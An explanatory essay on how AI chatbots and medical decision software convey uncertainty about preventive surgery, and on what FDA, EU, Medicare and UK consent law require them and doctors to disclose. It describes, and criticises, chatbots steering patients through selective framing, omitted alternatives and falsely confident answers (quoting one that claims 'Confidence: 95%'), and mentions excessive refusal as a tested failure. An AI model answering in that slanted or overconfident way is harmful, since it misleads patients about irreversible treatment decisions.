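An answer can push a patient towards surgery even if every sentence in it is true. A chatbot might open with the 72% lifetime risk and give the survival figures four paragraphs later, after she has stopped reading. It might say that surgery prevents 94% of cancers, or that about 85 in 100 women like her would have no cancer in the next ten years without surgery. It might leave out the option of yearly scans. In the online experiment about hip replacement, omitting physiotherapy did far more harm than people's mistakes about risk.

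Leaflets can do all this too, but a committee can review a leaflet before it is printed. A chatbot's answer depends on the question, and a woman who asks "why should I have the operation?" will probably get a list of reasons to have it. Dullabh and colleagues report a concern that personalised AI could create "echo chambers", reinforcing what users already believe. They also warn that patients may mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

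Having a doctor approve each message does not reliably catch errors. Dullabh and colleagues cite a study in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained errors. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty messages unedited. Omissions would presumably be even harder to spot, because there is no wrong sentence to notice.

### Explaining AI to patients before surgery

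Clinicians can also prepare patients for what they may read. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* (Gökmen and Demir Gökmen, November 2026) reports a Turkish trial that randomly assigned 120 people awaiting planned surgery to one of two short talks with a nurse. In one talk, lasting five to seven minutes, the nurse explained that AI may support clinicians but does not replace them, that the care team remains responsible, and that information from AI may be general or uncertain. The other covered routine preparation for surgery and did not mention AI.

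Shortly before the operation, anxiety on a scale from 4 to 20 averaged 9.3 after the talk about AI and 12.5 after the other talk. The difference was 2.6 points after adjustment for initial anxiety (interval 2.3 to 2.9). Patients who had heard about AI also felt more in control and less uncertain about it.

The talk about AI calmed these patients surprisingly well, given that no AI was used in their care. The effect was larger than psychological preparation for surgery usually achieves, and it was very uniform, with all 60 patients who heard the talk scoring at least one point lower than before. They knew which talk they had heard and filled in the questionnaires the same day, so some may have given the answers they thought the nurses wanted. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen think the talk probably did calm patients, but probably by less than the scores suggest.

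The lower uncertainty is harder to interpret because the questions closely followed the script and measured how uncertain patients felt, not whether their beliefs were right. The researchers acknowledge that some patients may have become wrongly certain. The trial is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that mentioning uncertainty will frighten patients before surgery. But the same talk also assured patients that professionals remained in charge, and that assurance may account for all of the calming effect.

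### Two answers to one question

Suppose the BRCA1 carrier asks a chatbot whether surgery will save her life. A weak answer might read:

> "Risk-reducing mastectomy is highly effective. It lowers your risk of breast cancer by over 90% and is likely to save lives, although individual results vary. Confidence: 95%."

She asked about dying, and the only figure about surgery concerns cancer. "Individual results vary" covers chance but not the thin evidence on survival, and she could easily take the 95% as her chance of being saved. A citation to one of the cohorts would make the answer more persuasive without fixing any of this. A better answer, using figures from the Dutch and Swedish cohorts, might read:

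> "It might, but most women like you would survive the next ten years with or without it. Of 1,000 who keep their breasts and have regular checks, about 17 die of breast cancer in that time. Surgery probably prevents some of those deaths, but the studies are too small to show how many. The evidence that surgery prevents cancer is much clearer. About 15 in 100 women get breast cancer within ten years without the operation, and about 1 in 100 with it. You could also have yearly scans and decide later, though a cancer could appear while you wait. Do you have MRI scans now, and what worries you most about each choice?"

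This answer addresses her question first and expresses different degrees of certainty about deaths and cancers. It mentions the alternative before asking for the facts that could change the advice. If she asks about the 17, the chatbot should add that the figure may be too high today and that the benefit of surgery may grow after ten years.

A language model should not produce these numbers from memory. Developers can store them in a short text that specialists have checked, and let the model handle the wording and the follow-up questions. Before release, they can test several hundred phrasings of the question, including frightened and leading ones, and count how often the replies include the survival figure and the option of scans. They would also need to test the answer with patients, since it is more than four times as long as the weak one and some women may stop reading after the first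 sentence.

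## What regulators and consent law require software and doctors to disclose

None of the main American or European rules on medical software explicitly requires a program to show how uncertain one patient's expected benefit is. The rules mostly concern what developers should tell clinicians about their data, test results and limits. Telling the patient about uncertainty is the doctor's job, and British professional guidance states that duty most directly. The software rules therefore give the least protection to a woman at home who asks a chatbot about surgery, because no doctor is part of the conversation.

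### When American law treats decision support as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision support that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on January 6 and reissued with a minor correction on January 29, explains how it reads them:

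1. The software does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis in the patient's record or a published study.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

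Software that fails any one of these is a device. The fourth criterion gives developers a reason to explain the basis for their software's recommendations, because doing so can keep it from being regulated as a device. In one of the guidance's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, and its label gives its purpose, its users and a summary of its performance. FDA would still treat it as a device, because the doctor can't see which facts it took from the record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or what most influenced the recommendation.

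The FDA does not review exempt software, so the doctor has to trust the developer's explanation. The guidance is also not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in another way.

### The exception for a single recommendation

Under the 2022 version of the guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options to meet the third criterion. According to the law firm Covington, this seemed to require developers to list alternatives even when only one treatment made sense. FDA still reads the law the same way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA's examples include a program that recommends one antibiotic and a program that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

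FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". For a healthy BRCA1 carrier, surgery and yearly scans are both appropriate, so a program that printed only "recommend mastectomy" should not qualify for the exception. Defibrillators are a harder case, since a developer could argue that only one option is appropriate for patients who meet the guideline for a device. But the PROFID researchers are running a trial because they doubt that this still holds after a heart attack. A developer who ignored that doubt could more easily claim the exception than one who took it seriously.

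### What the guidance asks software to tell clinicians

The FDA recommends that the software or its label identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs the software needs and explain in plain language how it works. The description of the data should let clinicians "assess whether the data is representative of their patient population". The validation results should show limits such as "sub-populations with untested or highly variable algorithm performance". The output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and other "knowns/unknowns", such as missing, damaged or unusual inputs.

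That last item is the closest the guidance comes to recommending disclosure of the uncertainty in an individual estimate, but it does not mention an interval. The unknowns it lists are faults in the input. In a worked example, software for people with lung disease warns the doctor about days with no step count and highly variable readings. "Unknowns" could be read more broadly, since FDA also writes that showing what is known and unknown about a patient may help professionals assess a recommendation's strengths and limits. But a developer could print "15.5%" with no range and still follow every recommendation on the list.

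The guidance deals better with the quality of the evidence. In another of its examples, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs gives the doctor the full study reports and a short summary of each study's strength, including the number of patients, whether it was randomised and what it compared. A mastectomy tool built this way would show the surgeon that nobody has run a randomised trial and that the main matched study recorded nine deaths. For this operation, those details are more useful than an interval around the estimated benefit, which doesn't account for confounding.

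FDA also wants developers to avoid information overload by first showing the details that matter most to the decision. That fits the layered display clinicians have asked for, but leaves developers to decide whether uncertainty belongs in the first layer.

### Three tools under the same test

| Tool | Position under the guidance | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator that gives a surgeon a woman's cancer risk from her recorded history and gene test result | Probably free of device rules, if it explains itself | Analysing the mammogram or raw gene sequence itself, or giving advice directly to the patient |
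| Model that reads heart tracings to predict sudden death | Medical device, because it analyses a pattern | Using only a doctor's written report of the tracing |
| Chatbot built to advise patients on preventive surgery | Medical device, because its user is not a health professional | Advising the surgeon instead, and meeting the other criteria |

The calculator's regulatory status follows from two of FDA's examples. One program uses family history, past mammogram results and BRCA1 status to suggest extra scans. FDA does not count it as a device if it also meets the fourth criterion. Another program estimates the risk of death after a lung transplant to support shared decision-making, and FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against it. But software that reads a file of the patient's gene variants and recommends treatment is a device. So is a cardiovascular risk tool that adds genetic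 data without established relevance, and a breast cancer calculator that includes newly discovered variants could also count as a device for the same reason.

Whether software counts as a device depends as much on who uses it as on what it calculates. If a developer offered the GET FACTS risk tool directly to women at home, without a genetic counsellor, it would become a device, although under older policies FDA may not enforce device requirements for low-risk patient software. Covington notes that the new guidance adds nothing on patient decision support or health chatbots, and that early drafts of the 2022 version proposed leniency for some of these tools.

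A clearer explanation of its output would not exempt the heart-tracing model from regulation. Michelle Tarver, who directs FDA's device centre, told a conference that developers must train AI on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate it in those patients, as MedTech Dive reported in April 2026. That is sensible for this model, because its Swedish cut-off flagged more than one in five recordings in American data. Such training and validation would make the risk estimate more reliable but would not establish that a defibrillator helps the people flagged.

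The tool most patients can reach is a general-purpose chatbot, which the table's third row doesn't cover. Commercial chatbots are currently outside FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive. The BRCA1 carrier may therefore get the same answer from a regulated product and an unregulated one, though only the regulated product's developer would have to show FDA anything.

### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

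FDA asks how it should regulate devices that generate text and other content in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on August 18, 2026. The paper is not draft guidance and changes no rule. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA's paper also leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices.

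The paper proposes rating each software function on how independently it acts and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. The scale for independence runs from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting by itself. MedTech Dive reports that a cardiovascular risk score belongs to the lowest class on that scale. That seems right for a bare percentage, but less clearly right for the words "high risk" on a heart tracing, which a cardiologist may take as a reason to implant a device.

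According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), FDA would judge how directive a chatbot's answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not turn an instruction into information. FDA would examine whole conversations, because a chat that begins with facts can drift into telling the patient what to do. Software for patients might rate higher on the second scale, since patients can't easily check the output.

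Developers would test the finished product on up to ten kinds of ability, one of which covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians. False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. Preventive treatment involves both, because the effect of mastectomy on survival is contested and the older defibrillator trials are outdated. A chatbot that wrote "likely to save lives. Confidence: 95%" about mastectomy ought to fail. One that refused to discuss survival might also fail, because a separate test penalises excessive refusal.

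This is the closest any FDA document comes to requiring software to be honest about uncertainty. But it tests the product's behavior across many questions, and would not necessarily make the product show each patient a range. Its value would also depend on the answer key, because a chatbot that expressed doubt would lose marks if the examiners treated "mastectomy saves lives" as settled.

#### Approving first and checking later

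FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the developer monitors it closely after release. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, whereas a study before release tests one version on one population. Adrienne Lenz, in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), is more doubtful that FDA will accept this trade. She notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed a similar one for other devices, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

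Monitoring could catch some failures of a surgical chatbot. Reviewers could read a sample of conversations each week and count how many left out yearly scans or the survival figures. But monitoring would not reveal in time that the predicted benefit was too large. Even in a group with a ten-year cancer risk of about 15%, only one or two women in 100 would get cancer in the first year without surgery, and deaths would come later still. Women would already have had the operation before anyone could detect the mistake from the results. For irreversible treatments, developers should establish the benefit figures before release and use monitoring to check how the software presents them.

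#### The comments and the guidance to come

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but objects to any presumption that tools for patients are riskier. It contrasts software that gives a patient material to discuss at her next appointment with software that tells her to change her medication immediately. The distinction is fair, and the BRCA1 carrier's chatbot could belong to the safer group, since no surgeon will operate based on a chat alone. But she may have already decided before the appointment, so a later consultation is an imperfect safeguard.

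The Chamber also wants tests to identify where a system is reliable and "what uncertainties remain", which is similar to what patients need to know. It complains that the line between informing and directing is not obvious, and asks the FDA for worked examples. Preventive surgery would be a good example. "About 15 in 100 women like you get breast cancer within ten years" only informs, "most women in your position choose surgery" is harder to classify, and "you should have surgery soon" directs.

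Groups representing healthcare providers argued that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument is reasonable for uncertainty, because a surgeon can't calculate an interval for a model whose training data she has never seen.

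FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include drafting guidance on generative AI and finishing its January 2025 draft guidance on the life cycle of AI devices (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A draft on generative AI would still need comments and revision before it became final.

The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. But Innolitics describes UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025, as using a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol for medical decisions. The two accounts may differ only on whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device. A similar split between conversation and medical decisions would suit a chatbot for preventive surgery.

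### Health records and Medicare

Since January 2025, another American rule, the health department's HTI-1, has required companies that want federal certification for their electronic health record systems to let users see information about the predictive models they supply. The rule lists 31 items, including the model's purpose, uses to avoid, the patients in its training data, how developers tested it on outside data, and measures of its validity and fairness. These items describe the model as a whole, and none requires an uncertainty interval around an individual patient's estimate.

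The list also doesn't cover a calculator that a surgeon opens on a website. It may not last either, because in December 2025 the department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove these "model card" requirements. Hospitals should check the proposal's status before relying on the list, and they can write the same items into their contracts regardless of the outcome.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, regulates the conversation with the patient rather than the software. Its 2018 coverage policy requires most patients getting their first defibrillator for primary prevention to have a formal shared decision-making meeting with a doctor or another qualified practitioner before the operation. The practitioner must use an evidence-based decision tool about defibrillators.

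This is a rare case in which a payer won't cover a preventive operation unless the patient has seen the evidence. But the policy doesn't specify how the tool should present uncertainty or how recent its evidence must be. A tool that cited only the early defibrillator trials could meet the requirement and still overstate the benefit for a patient on modern drugs. The policy also requires the meeting without requiring any check that the patient understood it, and the MiCHOICE trial showed that most patients can still know too little after using a decision aid.

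A high score from the heart-tracing model would not by itself qualify a patient for coverage, because the policy requires a condition such as a low ejection fraction or an inherited heart disorder. That gives doctors another reason to follow a high score with an ultrasound.

### European rules

European device law regulates software based first on what its manufacturer intends it to do. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, a middle class that requires assessment by an outside body. The class rises to IIb if a decision based on the software could cause serious harm or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A mastectomy calculator that is not regulated as a device in the United States would therefore probably need an outside assessment in Europe, and a strict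 assessor might put it in class IIb or III.

The manufacturer must state the expected benefits, performance and remaining risks in the instructions for use. For devices that diagnose or measure, it must also state the limits of accuracy. This accuracy requirement could support a demand for uncertainty intervals around a predicted ten-year benefit, but a manufacturer could reasonably argue that it doesn't apply because the prediction is not a measurement of anything in the patient's body.

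The European Union's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need an outside assessment, which it classes as high-risk. The instructions must give the system's level of accuracy, the metrics used, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups. The design must let the people overseeing the system interpret its output, override it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. In experiments, doctors have shown this bias by following confident but wrong advice.

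Here too, the accuracy figures describe the system as a whole. The heart-tracing model's developers could satisfy the Act's literal wording by reporting that it ranks 87% of pairs correctly. The duty to make output interpretable is a better argument for showing uncertainty, because a doctor can't properly interpret "15.5%" without knowing whether the data also fit 5% or 40%. Regulators could settle the matter by requiring systems to show this uncertainty in the technical standards that accompany the Act.

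The Act as adopted in 2024 applies the high-risk duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving them until August 2, 2028, and a month later it proposed changes to device law that would stop most of these duties from applying to medical devices directly. Manufacturers need to check the latest amended text before planning around either date. A simpler duty, to tell people that they are talking to an AI, starts on August 2, 2026. It covers general chatbots as well as medical ones, but this disclosure doesn't tell patients how accurate the AI's figures are.

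#### A patient's right to an explanation

The AI Act gives people a right to have some AI-assisted decisions explained, but only for listed uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare and triaging emergency patients. Software that advises a surgeon about one woman's treatment does not qualify as a listed use simply by being a medical device.

Data protection law may require further disclosure. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, with tighter limits for health data. It also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply if a hospital refused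 an operation to everyone below a certain score.

The right to an explanation applies less easily when a surgeon discusses a score and the patient then decides. Even where the right exists, it does not cover how uncertain the estimate is. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court required an understandable account of how the company had used a person's data, and suggested that the company might explain how different data would have changed the result. A woman could learn from such an account that her age raised her score without learning that few women had died in the studies behind the estimate.

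Britain's own data protection law now permits more automated decisions but still restricts those that use health data. Its medical device rules still follow older European law, which places much decision-support software in the lowest risk class and lets manufacturers declare their own compliance. British patients therefore depend more on what their doctors are required to tell them.

### What a doctor must tell the patient

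Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought serious injury was very unlikely and that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did become stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks in a recommended treatment, and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court added that whether a risk is material does not depend on its probability alone. A small chance of permanent numbness might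 matter greatly to one woman considering mastectomy and hardly at all to another.

The doctor still decides which alternatives are reasonable. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the widow of a man who died of a heart condition argued that his cardiologist should have discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with him. The cardiologist had not considered them appropriate because the patient was not in pain. The Supreme Court held that a doctor need not offer a treatment she judges unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. But once she has identified the reasonable options, she must tell the patient about all of them.

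For the BRCA1 carrier, yearly scans are plainly a reasonable alternative, so a surgeon who didn't mention them would probably breach the duty, even if the software had left them out. A cardiologist also doesn't have to offer a defibrillator just because a program suggested one, if responsible cardiologists agree that a high score on a heart tracing is not enough to justify one.

Some American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, while others require them to disclose what doctors customarily do. Under the second standard, a surgeon could legally say nothing about weak evidence if most surgeons did the same.

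### Is weak evidence of benefit a material fact?

Because the Montgomery test covers risks and alternatives but not weak evidence, one could argue that a surgeon satisfies it by describing the operation, its complications and the alternative of yearly scans, even if she never mentions that the effect on survival is uncertain.

That reading is too narrow, because the judgment also describes the aim of the conversation as helping the patient understand the expected benefits of treatment as well as its risks. Even if she is told the harms of surgery, she can't compare it with scans if she is given a misleading figure for its benefit. Every preventive operation also carries the risk that it won't benefit the patient. If a wrong figure makes that risk look smaller, correcting the figure is part of explaining the risk.

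The second half of the test strengthens the case. Many women who have a healthy breast removed hope to live longer. Their surgeon should know this, so she should tell those without a BRCA variant that studies have not shown a survival benefit for most women like them. This fact matters less for a woman who has said she only wants to stop having mammograms, though mentioning it would still be wise.

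An uncertainty is material only if it could change the patient's choice or contradicts her reason for wanting the operation. An interval of 11 to 18 cancers prevented per 100 women would not change the decision of a woman who would accept surgery to prevent five. The court warned doctors against bombarding patients with technical information, and a program would do that if it printed every interval and asked the patient to tick a box.

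A patient would still find it hard to win a case on this ground. She would have to show that her doctor knew or should have known about the weakness in the evidence. In *Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust* (2018), a woman with chronic pain after a hysterectomy lost partly because gynaecologists at the time did not generally know enough about that kind of pain to be required to warn her of it. She would also have to show that better information would have changed her decision, which is difficult if she wanted the operation for several reasons.

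Professional guidance in Britain goes beyond what the courts have clearly required. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, says in its 2020 guidance on consent that doctors must tell patients about the benefits, harms, uncertainties and likelihood of success of each option, including doing nothing. If the evidence for an option is unclear, doctors should say so. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, advises clinicians in its 2021 guideline on shared decision-making to use absolute risks over a stated period, personalise them where possible, and make clear how uncertain the figures are.

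A doctor can follow this guidance only if she knows about the uncertainty. If the screen shows only "15.5%", she has to find the studies or ask a specialist before the consultation, and a family doctor with ten minutes for each patient probably won't. The developer could add the range and a sentence on the evidence once for all users, but has no explicit duty to do so.
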